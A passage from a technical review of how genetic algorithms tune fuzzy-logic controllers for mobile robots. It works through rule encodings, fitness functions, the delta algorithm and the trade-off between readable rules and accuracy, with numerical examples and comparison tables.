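| D: 223 532 444 | 20, 20, 20, 30 | 10 | 6% |

Suppose selection picks A and B as parents and crossover cuts both after the third digit. One child takes the start of B and the end of A, giving 124 332 413, with a fitness of 40. The other takes the start of A and the end of B, giving 345 234 521, with a perfect fitness of 100, although both parents were mediocre.

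The winning table is still bad. Its seventh rule makes a robot that is far from the wall and heading away turn sharp left, which takes it further away. Its ninth makes a robot that is far off and heading toward the wall turn sharp right, straight at it. None of the four readings fires rules 1, 3, 7 or 9, so their digits had no effect on the score. A mutation could put the seventh digit back to 1, but the fitness would stay at 100 and selection would not favour the repair. An engineer who reads the table can find the fault in a minute, which is a practical reason to keep evolved rules readable.

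### Membership functions, rules or both

In 1991 Karr used a genetic algorithm to adjust the membership functions of a fuzzy controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, leaving the rules fixed. The same year, Thrift evolved the table of rules and kept the membership functions fixed. According to Hoffmann's *Soft Computing Techniques for the Design of Mobile Robot Behaviours*, a preprint from about 1997, adjusting the membership functions mainly improves an existing controller, while learning the rules can start from no knowledge.

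Akbarzadeh-T and colleagues encoded a triangular membership function by turning each of its three corner points into a binary number of n digits, which allows 2ⁿ positions, and joining the numbers into one string. The wall follower has eleven labels, so letting the corners of every triangle move freely would add 33 numbers to the nine digits of its rules.

Searching for the peaks and the conclusions together causes a difficulty that neither search has alone. Suppose one string puts the peak of "near" at 0 cm and the peak of "suitable" at 50 cm, with the conclusions 345 234 123. Another puts "near" at 50 cm and "suitable" at 0 cm, with the conclusions 234 345 123. The two controllers drive identically, but a child with the peaks of the first and the conclusions of the second makes the robot drive straight on when it is touching the wall and turn away when it is at the right distance. Akbarzadeh-T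 and colleagues called this the problem of competing conventions, in which several strings stand for the same controller and crossing them can produce a bad one.

They avoided it by evolving only the membership functions, reasoning that an operator can usually supply the rules but is less precise about where the labels begin and end. They filled the first population with mutated copies of an expert's controller instead of random strings, a method they named grandparenting. In simulation, ten generations cut the time a flexible robot arm took to reach its position by 0.34 seconds, or 11 per cent, and its overshoot by 54 per cent.

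### A rule base, a rule, or one rule at a time

A string can represent a whole controller or only part of one. Mucientes, Moreno and colleagues (2007) distinguished three schemes for this in *Design of a fuzzy controller in mobile robotics using genetic algorithms*.

In the Pittsburgh approach, each string is a complete knowledge base, as in the round above, so the score measures how well the rules work together. This takes a lot of computing time, because the algorithm must test every knowledge base in the population, and for a robot controller each test may be a full simulated drive.

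In the Michigan approach, each string is a single rule, such as "if near and parallel, then left", and the whole population forms the rule base. There is only one controller to run, but the algorithm has to divide credit for its success among the rules, which brings back the credit assignment problem. A rule can receive a high payoff even if it combines poorly with the rules that fire alongside it. Vallejo Rodríguez and Benet Gilabert (2005), in *Evolutionary Learning of Fuzzy Rules in a Modified Classifier System for Mobile*, used this kind of approach with the Khepera, a miniature robot 55 mm across that many laboratories used.

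Iterative rule learning also uses one string per rule, but each run of the algorithm returns only its best rule. The program adds that rule to the rule base, removes the training examples the rule covers and runs the search again, until the rule base solves the problem. This keeps each search small, but no score measures how well a new rule will work with the others.

### What the fitness functions counted

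A robot can avoid every collision by turning on the spot. Hoffmann, who was evolving a wall follower for a robot with five ultrasonic sensors, therefore multiplied the time t before a collision by the distance d between the robot's starting point and the place where it stopped:

F = Σ tᵢ × dᵢ, summed over the training runs i.

Hoffmann and Pfister (1997), in *Evolutionary design of a fuzzy knowledge base for a mobile robot*, trained the robot in corridors that combined straight stretches, side branches and dead ends. The robot started twice in each corridor, facing opposite ways. They also used a second genetic algorithm to evolve the corridors, so that controllers mostly faced those in which earlier generations had failed. This reduces the danger from untested rules, but only for situations that the corridors can contain.

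Hoffmann protected readability through the way he coded the rules, although his formula did not include it. Each of his five distance variables had five labels, and three further variables, supplied by a small neural network that recognised walls and dead ends, had two each. A complete table would have held 5⁵ × 2³ = 25,000 rules. He instead wrote each rule as a list of pairs, a variable and a label, in any order and of any length. If the wall follower's distance, heading and turn are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the list (1,1)(3,4) means "if near, then left", whatever the heading. A list can also join two labels for the same variable with "or" by naming both. Hoffmann's evolved rule bases normally needed fewer than 200 rules.

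Hoffmann's controller ignores a general rule when a more specific one also fires. A short rule such as "If near, then left" is therefore true only where no longer rule overrides it, and the reader has to look for the exceptions.

Hoffmann also kept the labels readable by having his program tune one scaling factor for all the distance inputs and another for the steering output, so no label moved by itself. If the distance factor were 2, the robot would treat 25 cm as it had treated 50 cm before, and every distance label would shrink by half. Someone who knows this factor can still read all the rules. Hoffmann presented this as a compromise between clear rules and the best control, but gave no measurement of the lost performance.

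Akbarzadeh-T and colleagues kept the words in the strings themselves by using genetic programming, in which each individual is a program in the form of a tree. The branches hold "if", "and" and "then", the leaves hold variables and labels, and crossover swaps whole subtrees. They used it to write activation rules like those of Tunstel's rover, a job for which experts had little advice to give. The conditions concerned the range to the nearest obstacle, the distance to the goal and the direction of the goal. A run that reached the goal scored 100. Any other run scored

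100 / (γ × (1 + 10e)),

where e is the normalised distance left to the goal, and γ is 2 after a collision and 1 otherwise. A robot that ran out of time with e = 0.1 got 50 points, and one that crashed there got 25. The fitness was the average over five simulated rooms.

They evolved populations of only 10 to 20 rule bases for 10 to 15 generations, so they scored at most 300 rule bases per run. One evolved set of 12 rules steered the simulated robot through a larger space than any it had trained in. The team then moved evolved rules to the real robot LOBOt, which was 75 cm tall and had 16 sonar sensors. Without a map, it drove through corridors and doors and got close to a goal almost 20 metres away in a straight line. They presented this one run as representative but gave no success rate or comparison with hand-written rules.

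Two studies compared their evolved controller with something else. In one of them, *Evolutionary Learning of a Fuzzy Controller for a Mobile Robot* (Halal and Dumitrache, 2007), a simulated Khepera robot followed a track to a target. The first hand-written controller took 105 seconds and left the track, and a revised one took 55 seconds. Halal and Dumitrache then encoded 34 numbers for the membership functions and 36 for the conclusions of 18 rules in one string, and evolved a population of 50 strings for 500 generations. The evolved controller took 39 seconds. The fitness function added up terms for speed, time on the track, distance from obstacles, arrival and time saved, and had no term for readability.

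They printed the winning rules as 36 digits but gave two contradictory keys for reading them. In the key for their hand-written rules, 5 means full speed ahead. If the evolved rules follow the order of the hand-written table, that key would make a robot with obstacles close on every side drive both wheels forward at full speed. In the key beside the result, 5 means full reverse, and the rule for open space would make the robot back up. The 39-second time may be right, but a reader cannot tell from the printed rules how the robot achieved it.

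Hui and Pratihar, in *Mobile Robot Navigation*, compared a genetic-fuzzy controller with the common potential field method, in which the target attracts the robot, obstacles repel it, and the robot follows the combined force. Their simulated car had to cross a square of about 20 metres among 16 moving obstacles. The fuzzy controller's inputs were the distance and angle of the most critical obstacle, and its outputs were a change of direction and an acceleration. With four labels for distance and five for angle, it had at most 20 rules.

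They coded it in 440 bits. Forty set the widths of the triangles, and 20 switched the rules on or off, one bit per rule. The other 380 gave each rule 19 bits, and the number of 1s among those 19 selected one of 20 possible conclusions. This coding favors conclusions in the middle of the list. There are 92,378 ways to write nine 1s in 19 bits and only one way to write none, so a random first population rarely contains the conclusions at either end.

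The algorithm minimised a fitness value that measured how far the robot fell short of driving straight ahead at maximum acceleration, averaged over 200 training scenes. A predicted collision added 200, and a moment when no rule fired, or a movement the robot could not physically make, added 2,000. The search ended with 12 rules. Hui and Pratihar then removed two more using an importance factor, the probability of a rule multiplied by the worth of its conclusion. They gave the highest worth to going straight at full acceleration, so rules that turned or slowed the robot counted for less from the start. They removed a rule only if the remaining rules still covered every situation.

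The fuzzy controller was faster than the potential field on all 20 new scenes. However, the researchers had optimised the fuzzy controller on 200 scenes, while the potential field, as they acknowledged, had no built-in optimisation. The result shows that the training helped, but it gives little reason to credit the fuzzy rules, since nobody tuned the potential field with the same effort. All the runs were simulations.

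Hui and Pratihar's ten rules are few enough to read, but one of them looks reckless. If the obstacle is very near and straight ahead, the car goes straight ahead with very high acceleration. Hui and Pratihar explained that the obstacle is moving, and that the car does best to cross the predicted meeting point before the obstacle arrives. A reader needs that explanation to understand the rule's purpose, even though the rule is in plain words.

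Only Cho and Lee among these teams charged the robot for complexity. Cho and Lee (1998), in *Behavior analysis of genetic fuzzy controller for an autonomous robot*, evolved a controller for a simulated Khepera with eight infrared sensors and four labels for each, a combination that would need 4⁸ = 65,536 rules in a complete table. Their strings held the membership functions and at most ten rules, and the score was

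fitness = distance moved + 500 × checkpoints reached − 3 × collisions − 100 × rules − 10 × membership functions.

Each rule thus lowered the score as much as 33 collisions did, so a rule base could score better after dropping a rule that had prevented 30 collisions. Cho and Lee had chosen the weights by trial. Starting from 200 random strings, the search took fewer than 100 generations to find a controller that completed the course with seven effective rules. One rule drives both wheels forward when one of the sensors reads "very far". Another runs the left wheel backward at high speed and the right wheel forward when the same sensor reads "very close". This second rule turned the robot left out of a closed corridor.

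With so few rules, Cho and Lee could work out which ones produced wall following, which produced obstacle avoidance and which produced the escape from dead ends. They described the two penalties as a way to get a compact system, and did not test whether anyone else could understand it. Mucientes and Casillas listed the designer's ability to choose the balance between interpretability and accuracy as one of the advantages of evolutionary algorithms. The designer has to build that choice into the score, as Cho and Lee did, or into the coding, as Hoffmann did.

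### The delta algorithm

Mucientes, Moreno, Bugarín and Barro controlled the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy with a single parameter, delta, set between 0 and 1. Their method, a form of iterative rule learning, produced a wall-following controller with the same four inputs and two outputs as that of Mucientes and Casillas. Besides delta, the designer supplies a scoring function and, for each variable, its range and a precision p, which is the step by which the search moves along that variable. The algorithm determines the rest, including the number of labels and their shapes.

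First the designer covers the inputs with example situations. With the steps that Mucientes and colleagues chose, among them 20 cm for distance and 5 degrees for heading, a full grid has 27,360 situations. The program finds the best action for each one, judging an action by the state that it leads to:

score = 1 / (100 × |distance − reference| / 0.2 + 10 × |top speed − speed| / 0.125 + |heading| / 5 + 1),

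in metres, metres per second and degrees. A perfect state scores 1. One step of error in distance weighs as much as ten steps in speed or a hundred in heading, weights that the team set by judgement.

A rule covers an example if all its conditions match to some degree above 0 and its action scores more than delta times the best possible score for that example. When the ideal action is a 30-degree turn, for instance, a rule that turns the robot 20 degrees may still cover the example if delta is low enough.

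Each fuzzy set is a trapezoid. It has degree 1 between two points b and c and falls to 0 one step beyond them, or at the end of the range if that comes sooner. A distance set with b at 0.4 m and c at 0.8 m therefore begins at 0.2 m and ends at 1.0 m. The string for a rule is the list of b and c for every variable, and the search runs as follows:

1. Pick examples at random that no rule in the final rule base covers yet, and make from each a rule that fits that one example. The population has 300 rules.
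2. Give each rule a fitness equal to the number of still uncovered examples that it covers. Delete any rule that matches an example but fails the delta test on it, and fill the gaps with copies of the best rules.
3. Select rules in proportion to fitness, cross them with probability 0.2, and mutate each number with probability 0.4. A mutation moves the number one step up, one step down or not at all, so it widens or narrows a fuzzy set by one step. The best rules survive unchanged.
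4. After 50 generations, add the best rule to the final rule base. Where rules have the same conditions but different conclusions, prefer the one whose action has the higher average score.
5. Mark the examples that this rule covers, so that they earn nothing for later rules. Return to step 1 unless every example has a rule.

Delta controls the size of the rule base through the deletion in step 2. A rule gains fitness by widening its conditions, but the program deletes it once they cover a situation that its action handles too badly. A high delta leads to earlier deletion, so the rules stay narrow and the program needs many of them. A low delta gives few, broad rules and coarser control.

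Values below 0.06 gave no working controller, and 0.06 gave 100 rules. At 0.06, when the best action would bring the robot to a perfect state, a competing action passes the test only if its distance error is no more than 3 cm. But the worst state in the whole range still scores about 1/1,300, so every possible action passes once even the best one leaves the robot 16 cm or more from its reference distance. Only the average score in step 4 then favours the better actions.

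Raising delta mainly made the robot move more smoothly. The average change of speed between control cycles, which the team used to measure smoothness and accuracy, differed by more than 65 per cent between the best and worst settings, while the average distance from the wall differed by about 7 per cent and the average speed by about 3 per cent. A designer who does not mind jerky movement could therefore use the smallest rule base.

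Mucientes and colleagues tested the 100-rule controller ten times in each of three simulated environments that had not been used for learning. The robot was meant to stay 51 cm from the wall but averaged between 63 and 70 cm. It drove at 48 to 57 cm per second, close to its limit of 61. They attributed the distance error to the many corners, where the sensors can lose the wall and turning fast matters more than keeping the distance. An earlier controller from the same group, with 313 hand-written rules that could also refer to past readings, changed speed more smoothly and followed the contour more closely, but it took far longer to design.

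Neither the count in step 2 nor the average in step 4 includes a term for readability. Delta limits the number of rules, but each rule has its own fuzzy sets, so 100 rules with four inputs can use up to 400 different trapezoids. The 80-rule controllers in the first section used 13 input labels in all. The team listed the interpretability of the rules as something to improve, and the loss of interpretability became a research subject in itself.

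### From the simulator to the robot, and to the present

Most of these controllers ran only in simulation. Mucientes (2009), in *Weighted Linguistic Rules to Control an Autonomous Robot*, complained that learning took long, designs depended on the environment, and most studies either reported only simulations or needed heavy tuning before the controller worked on a robot. Hoffmann was more optimistic. He wrote that controllers from his earlier simulations had performed identically on the real robot, and thought fuzzy control tolerates noise well enough to make up for a simplified simulator.

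Engineers still tune robot rules in this way. *Trajectory tracking control of a mobile robot using fuzzy logic controller* (2024) describes a two-wheeled robot for which a genetic algorithm reduced the number of rules and particle swarm optimisation, another population-based search, set the membership functions. Golkhatab, Shahmansoorian and Davoudi (2025), in *Evolutionary Fuzzy Force Control for Effective Mobile Robot Navigation*, combined the two methods that Hui and Pratihar had compared. Their fuzzy controller sets the weights that a potential field gives to repulsion from the nearest obstacle and attraction to the target. They evolved it with 100 candidates over 25 generations, in two simulated scenes that differed only in the obstacle's position, and then ran it on a real TurtleBot3, a small commercial research robot.

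The score used by Golkhatab and colleagues has no term for readability either, and as printed it favours longer successful paths, although they wanted short ones. A successful run earns the distance travelled, a failed run earns −100, and the algorithm maximises the total. The search produced five rules. After reading them, Golkhatab and colleagues judged three redundant and deleted those by hand. The remaining two give repulsion a high weight if the obstacle is close compared with the target and lies in nearly the same direction, and a low weight if the directions differ widely.

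## How tuning for accuracy made the rules harder to read

Nearly all the searches described so far scored a controller only on how well it drove. Such a search keeps any change that lowers the error, even one that makes the rules harder to follow. Six kinds of change recur, and one tuned controller can contain several of them.

### Labels that drift

One of the most common ways to tune a fuzzy controller is to keep its rules unchanged and move the corners of its triangular membership functions. Suppose an algorithm does this to the wall follower. "Near", which had its peak at 0 cm, becomes a triangle with corners at 10, 40 and 70 cm. "Suitable" now has corners at 15, 45 and 75 cm, and "far" still begins at 50 cm.

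At the earlier reading of 35 cm and +9 degrees, "near" now applies to degree 25/30 = 0.83 and "suitable" to degree 20/30 = 0.67. Rules 2, 3, 5 and 6 fire at 0.8, 0.2, 0.67 and 0.2, and the command is 15 degrees per second instead of 12.9. If the correct command in the training data was 15 at that reading, the tuning has removed the whole error without changing the wording of the nine rules.

However, "near" and "suitable" now mean almost the same thing. A wall at 40 cm is fully near and also suitable to degree 0.83. The area the two triangles share, divided by the area they cover together, has risen from 0.20 to 0.72. When the robot is parallel to the wall, rule 2 turns it left if the wall is near, and rule 5 drives it straight if the distance is suitable. Both rules fire between 15 and 70 cm. The robot settles at 62.5 cm, where "near" and "far" apply equally and their turns cancel, but a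 reader of the rules might guess 45 cm, the peak of "suitable".

At 5 cm no distance label applies, so no rule fires. With the default that Mucientes and Casillas used, the robot then drives straight on at its current speed. At 30 cm per second and an angle of +9 degrees, it hits the wall in about a second, whereas the original rules would have turned it left at 21.7 degrees per second. The change is also abrupt, since at 11 cm the tuned controller still turns the robot left at 30 degrees per second. This doesn't affect the training score if no training example has a distance below 10 cm.

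This drift destroys two properties that Casillas, Cordón and colleagues called coverage and distinguishability in *Accuracy Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Linguistic Fuzzy Modeling*. Coverage means that some label applies at every reading, and distinguishability means that each label marks out its own range. Researchers later imposed both as constraints on the search.

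A search can also reshape a label by changing one exponent instead of three corners. Squaring the membership degrees of "near", which is Zadeh's operation for "very", lowers the command at 35 cm from 12.9 to 8.7, but the label in the table is still "near". If the search squares the label in a single rule and the table shows "very near" in that rule, the wording stays accurate.

### Sets that belong to one rule

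Shared labels restrict the search, because changing "near" alters rules 1, 2 and 3 together. Giving rule 3 its own version of "near", which falls to degree 0 at 80 cm instead of 50, makes the robot turn away earlier when it is heading for the wall without changing its commands when it is parallel. At 45 cm and +36 degrees, for example, the command rises from 18.3 to 23.1 degrees per second.

With shared labels, the designer would need an extra label and a new row of rules to get the same effect. Casillas and colleagues described this as a general weakness of a uniform grid, which is equally fine everywhere even though the desired behaviour may change quickly in one region and hardly at all in another.

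After tuning, "near" means one thing in rule 3 and another in rule 2, so in practice engineers stop using the word and print the corners of the triangle instead. Casillas, Cordón and colleagues wrote in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling* that such sets cannot be interpreted. A single set is still readable, since anyone can understand "between 0 and 80 cm", but their claim is fair for a whole controller. For example, the TSK controllers of Mucientes and colleagues had about 95 rules, each with four input sets of its own.

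Rule-specific sets also arise without tuning. Some methods group the training examples into clusters and make one rule from each cluster, using the cluster's extent along each input as the rule's set for that input. Guillaume and Charnomordic (2004), in *Generating an interpretable family of fuzzy partitions from data*, pointed out that nothing then keeps the sets along one input distinct, and that they are unlikely to be distinct.

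### Rules with numerical weights

A rule weight is a number, here between 0 and 1, that multiplies the rule's degree of firing before the controller takes the average:

command = Σ mₕ wₕ cₕ / Σ mₕ wₕ,

where mₕ is the degree to which rule h fires, wₕ its weight and cₕ the centre of its conclusion. Weights let a search correct the way neighbouring rules blend without touching the labels.

Give rule 5 (suitable and parallel, go straight) a weight of 0.5 and leave the others at 1. At 35 cm and +9 degrees the command becomes

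(0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.2 × 20) / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.2) = 18 / 1.05 ≈ 17.1.

The unweighted rules produced exactly this command when rule 2 changed from "left" to "sharp left", a change an engineer would see in the table. The weight has the same effect at this reading without changing any of the words.

A rule's weight is meaningful only in comparison with the weights of neighbouring rules, so a low weight does not mean that a rule is unimportant. When a rule fires alone, its weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. At 50 cm and parallel, only rule 5 fires, and the robot goes straight whether the rule's weight is 1 or 0.01. Mucientes and colleagues rated the interpretability of weighted rules "good", one grade below that of plain rules.

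Giving one rule two conclusions has a similar effect. Casillas and colleagues suggested reading such a rule as "between left and sharp left". If rule 2 has both conclusions, a reader might expect a combined conclusion of 30 and a command of 15. But the controller treats the pair as two rules, each firing at 0.3, so the conclusion of 30 counts twice and the command is 17.6.

### Rules split into finer ones

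A designer who wants more precision in one part of a task can use finer labels for that part alone. In the version that Mucientes and colleagues used, a program first learns rules with coarse labels and measures each rule's error on the examples that rule covers. It then splits every rule whose error is at least 1.3 times that of the whole rule base. The finer labels are half as far apart, so n labels become 2n − 1. On the wall follower, three distance labels at 0, 50 and 100 cm become five, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 cm.

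If rule 2 performs badly, as many as 15 rules can replace it, because three of the finer distance labels overlap "near" and all five finer heading labels overlap "parallel". Mucientes and colleagues started from a grid of 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations. Refining everything would have given 7 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 315, but their controllers had between 71 and 91 rules because some rules were left unrefined.

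The reader now has to learn two sets of labels. The coarse "suitable" covers 0 to 100 cm, while the finer label with the same peak covers only 25 to 75 cm. The new labels also need names, such as "rather near". The neighbouring coarse rules still fire in the region that the finer rules describe. At 35 cm and +9 degrees, for example, rule 5 fires at 0.7, so the reader can't work out the command from the finer rules alone.

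### Conclusions that become formulas

A few TSK formulas can replace many one-word conclusions, but the reader has to do arithmetic to understand them. Fitting the formulas to data makes them harder to interpret, because the data determine the rules' combined output but often don't determine the individual formulas.

Take a robot parallel to the wall and at most 50 cm from it, with the original labels. "Near" applies to degree 1 − distance/50 and "suitable" to degree distance/50. One possible pair of rules gives both labels the same formula:

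- if distance is near, then turn = 20 − 0.4 × distance;
- if distance is suitable, then turn = 20 − 0.4 × distance.

Another pair is:

- if distance is near, then turn = 20 + 0.6 × distance;
- if distance is suitable, then turn = −30 + 0.6 × distance.

The two pairs produce the same command at every distance from 0 to 50 cm. At 25 cm, the second pair blends 35 and −15 in equal parts to get 10, which the first pair gives directly. Read on its own, though, the second pair's first rule makes a robot near the wall turn away harder the farther it is from the wall, the opposite of what the controller does. Because the two pairs have identical errors, a score based on accuracy does not favor the readable one.

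Casillas and colleagues noted that, in general, ending rules in formulas greatly improves the fit but obscures the action each rule suggests. Some researchers responded by also scoring how well each formula fits the data in the region its rule covers. A milder change is to end each rule in its own number. For example, rules 2 and 6, which both used to end in "left", might end in 17.3 and 22.8. The conditions stay in words, so the reader loses only the shared words for the conclusions.

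### More rules

When rules share labels, the direct way to gain precision is to add labels, which multiplies the rules. Learning programs also add unhelpful rules. Casillas and colleagues listed redundant rules, which repeat what other rules already do; erroneous rules; and conflicting rules that do harm only in combination.

Even a redundant rule can change what the robot does. If a program leaves a second copy of rule 5 in the rule base, the rule counts twice in the average, and the command at 35 cm and +9 degrees falls from 12.9 to 8.6. A reader who skips the duplicate will wrongly predict 12.9.

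Rule-specific sets should, in principle, limit this growth. Casillas and colleagues expected that a controller without the rigid grid could usually do the same work with far fewer rules. In the robot experiments of Mucientes and colleagues, however, TSK controllers with free sets and formulas had 93 to 98 rules in most runs where the full grid had 80 combinations, and 118 to 156 where it had 108. A designer may therefore give up the words shared across rules and still get more rules than the full grid would have.

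### How researchers came to see a trade-off

Casillas and colleagues traced the conflict between interpretability and accuracy to Zadeh's 1973 argument about precision and significance. That argument concerned what people can say about complex systems, and it does not by itself imply that a nine-rule controller must become less readable to become more accurate. For most of the 1990s, few researchers examined whether it must. Most assumed that if-then rules were readable and reported only the error.

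The two styles came to be called "descriptive", where rules share labels, and "approximate", where each rule has its own fuzzy sets. *A Three-Stage Evolutionary Process for Learning Descriptive and Approximate Fuzzy-Logic-Controller Knowledge Bases* (Cordón and Herrera, 1997) presented one evolutionary process for learning both. *Hybridizing genetic algorithms with sharing scheme and evolution strategies* (Cordón and Herrera, 2001) dealt only with approximate systems, and its stated purpose was accuracy.

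Guillaume (2001), in *Designing fuzzy inference systems from data*, then questioned the assumption that fuzzy rules are inherently easy to interpret. He observed that researchers took this for granted and judged their methods by a numerical index of performance. He thought the assumption could be wrong for systems with many variables, or where the fuzzy sets that a program generates mean nothing to an expert. He set three conditions for a set of rules to count as interpretable and used them to compare the main families of methods. Such conditions usually included meaningful labels, few rules, and rules that mention only the variables they need.

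The trade-off became a research programme with two volumes published in 2003. *Interpretability Issues in Fuzzy Modeling* (Casillas, Cordón and colleagues, 2003) collected 27 chapters, most of them on making fuzzy models easier to read. The 15 chapters of its companion volume took the opposite route, starting with a readable model and loosening it to gain accuracy. Both volumes open by dividing the field into linguistic modelling, which puts readability first, and precise modelling, which puts accuracy first and relies on TSK rules or rule-specific fuzzy sets.

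The same chapters place four strategies on a scale from "very good interpretability and acceptable accuracy" to "bad interpretability and extremely good accuracy". The scale is a sketch of expectations and isn't based on measurements. The four editors thought the field had drifted because fuzzy systems were easy to design and spreading fast, and researchers had used their flexibility to improve accuracy while neglecting the words that make the rules readable.

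The old assumption that fuzzy systems are interpretable however people design them lasted well beyond 2003. The editorial *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* calls this belief widespread but misleading. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) repeats the complaint for systems that programs extract from data, and adds that a flat list of rules cannot cope with many inputs.

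### What the looser forms gained on a robot

The scale of 2003 implies that a designer who gives up words gets accuracy in return. Mucientes and colleagues produced figures that can test this, although they learned each controller separately and did not loosen a single one step by step. Their simulated robot was meant to follow a wall at 50 cm and 60 cm per second, on circuits that had played no part in the learning. They defined the error as

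error = 0.9 × |average distance − 50| + 0.1 × |average speed − 60|.

A perfect lap scores 0, but so does a full-speed lap in which the robot swings between 40 and 60 cm, because only the average distance counts.

The narrowest comparison is between a plain controller and one with weights, both built with the same labels, the same 5,070 training examples and no penalty on the number of rules. The plain controller had 72 rules and the weighted one 79. On a 70-metre circuit, the error was 6.34 with the plain controller and 2.44 with the weighted one. On a 43-metre circuit with more corners, the error rose from 5.37 to 7.33 with weights, and on an 86-metre circuit with four doors it barely changed, from 2.04 to 2.05. The rise on the 43-metre circuit may be chance, because the weighted controller's average distance there had a standard deviation of 5 cm between laps. The two controllers also came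 from different search algorithms, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

The table compares all the forms. Each error is an average over six controllers learned from the same 5,070 examples with different penalties on the number of rules.

| Form of the rules | Fuzzy sets for the inputs | Rules | Error, 70 m | Error, 43 m | Error, 86 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 13 shared labels | 63–72 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
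| Words and weights | 13 shared labels | 52–79 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Words, weights and split rules | 11 coarse and 18 finer shared labels | 76–91 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Formulas | separate sets for each rule | 93–96 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The plainest rules had the lowest error on two of the three circuits, and the form that Mucientes and colleagues rated most flexible had the highest error on the same two. On those circuits, giving up the words in the rules did not improve accuracy.

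That result depends on the labels. The plain controllers in the table had five labels for heading. When Mucientes and colleagues gave heading only three and spread the others over the remaining inputs, the plain controllers' error rose to 8.4 on the 70-metre circuit and 5.7 on the 43-metre one, with 81 to 95 rules. The formula controllers' error fell to 4.9 and 4.4, with about 120 rules. Mucientes and colleagues explained that keeping the right distance depends heavily on classifying the heading precisely, and that the more flexible forms can make up for poor labels. If each form has the labels that suit it, the errors on those two circuits average about 4.9 for the plain controllers and 4.7 for the formula controllers, which are slightly more accurate but need roughly 50 more rules and lose every shared label.

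### Why the simpler controller can also be the more accurate one

If the search is good enough, a more flexible controller fits the training data at least as well as a stricter one, because the flexible form includes the stricter one as a special case. A plain controller is a weighted controller whose weights are all 1, and shared labels are rule-specific fuzzy sets that happen to be identical. In this sense the trade-off is unavoidable, but the flexible controller may still be less accurate on new readings.

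The advantage usually disappears because of overfitting. Suppose an engineer records a human driver, and at 35 cm and +9 degrees the driver's hand slips and the recorded command is 21 degrees per second. The nine plain rules give 12.9 there and cannot come much closer without increasing the error on other examples. A search that can adjust weights may lower rule 5's weight to 0.2, which gives 21.4 and nearly removes the error on that example. But at 45 cm and parallel to the wall, where the robot needs a correction of 2 degrees per second, it now turns at 7.1.

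Mucientes and colleagues warned that models that are too complex or flexible can do very well on training data but behave inconsistently on the real system. Casillas and colleagues noted that restrictions that keep labels distinct also reduce the risk of overfitting, and that removing redundant or conflicting rules may improve performance on new cases. They called interpretability and accuracy contradictory aims, but they defined accuracy as closeness to the real system, and by that definition simplifying a controller can improve both.

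The robot results are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. Overfitting would show as a gap between the error on the training examples and the driving error, but the published comparison gives only the driving error. The looser forms may instead have done worse because the search failed to find the good controllers in a much larger space. Overfitting to noise is less likely here than with examples recorded from a human driver, because a program calculated the right command for every training example from the robot's equations of motion.

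Simplicity alone does not guarantee good performance, either. With only three labels for heading, the plain controllers performed worst of the forms tested on both circuits, behind those that used weights or formulas. Adding two heading labels removed most of the difference and kept every rule in words.

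## Constraints, simplification and multi-objective search, 1995 to 2013

Mucientes and colleagues gained accuracy by adding the right labels for heading, but designers cannot count on this working in general. To keep an automatic search from making the labels hard to interpret, researchers limited how far it could move each label, simplified the labels and rules afterwards, or had it score candidates on readability as well as error.

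### Conditions for a readable label

Valente de Oliveira's *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (1999) proposed constraints that keep labels meaningful in words when neural networks or evolutionary algorithms tune their membership functions. His companion paper, *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling* (1999), starts from the properties a membership function needs for people to recognise it as a word, and gives constraints that secure those properties, so nobody has to judge the finished functions by eye.

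Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, list five criteria from this work. For a variable x whose labels have membership functions μ₁ to μₙ, one way to write them as conditions is:

- **Coverage:** at every x, the largest of μ₁(x), …, μₙ(x) is at least ε, a minimum that the designer sets.
- **Distinguishability:** the overlap between any two labels stays below a maximum.
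- **Normality:** each label reaches degree 1 somewhere in the range.
- **Moderate number:** n is small, usually five or seven and never more than nine.
- **Natural zero:** if zero has a meaning for the variable, one label has its peak there.

The original distance labels of the wall follower meet all five conditions. They form a strong partition of triangles, so at any reading at least one label has degree 0.5 or more. The drifted labels from the previous section meet only two conditions, since there are still three labels and each still reaches degree 1. They fail the other three because no label applies at 5 cm, "near" and "suitable" almost coincide, and no label peaks at the wall.

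Fazendeiro and Valente de Oliveira, in *Semantic issues in the tuning of fuzzy systems with genetic algorithms*, applied such constraints to a controller for neuromuscular blockade, the muscle relaxation that anaesthetists induce with drugs. They wanted to keep the labels meaningful without sacrificing performance.

The conditions concern one variable at a time, so a controller can meet all of them and still have thousands of rules.

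### A range for each corner

A search can respect such conditions most simply if each corner of a triangle has a range it may not leave. For a label with corners a, b and c, Gacto and colleagues allowed the tuned corners a′, b′ and c′ to lie within

a − (b − a)/2 ≤ a′ ≤ a + (b − a)/2,

b − (b − a)/2 ≤ b′ ≤ b + (c − b)/2,

c − (c − b)/2 ≤ c′ ≤ c + (c − b)/2.

Each corner can therefore move at most halfway to its neighbour. The table gives the ranges for the wall follower, with "near" treated as a full triangle that begins at −50 cm.

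| Label | Original corners (cm) | Left corner | Peak | Right corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | −50, 0, 50 | −75 to −25 | −25 to 25 | 25 to 75 |
| suitable | 0, 50, 100 | −25 to 25 | 25 to 75 | 75 to 125 |
| far | 50, 100, 150 | 25 to 75 | 75 to 125 | 125 to 175 |

These ranges rule out the drifted "near", which had its left corner at 10 cm and its peak at 40 cm, but allow the drifted "suitable", which had corners at 15, 45 and 75 cm.

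The ranges keep two neighbouring peaks from passing each other, but the peaks can still meet. Both "near" and "suitable" may become the triangle with corners at −25, 25 and 75 cm, which makes the two labels identical. The labels can also move too far apart. If "near" ends at 25 cm and "suitable" begins there, a robot parallel to the wall turns at 20 degrees per second just below 25 cm and drives straight just above it, as it would if the labels had sharp boundaries. Gacto and colleagues claimed only that the ranges keep the labels intact to a reasonable level, and they added a measure of how much each label had changed.

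### Moving a label only sideways

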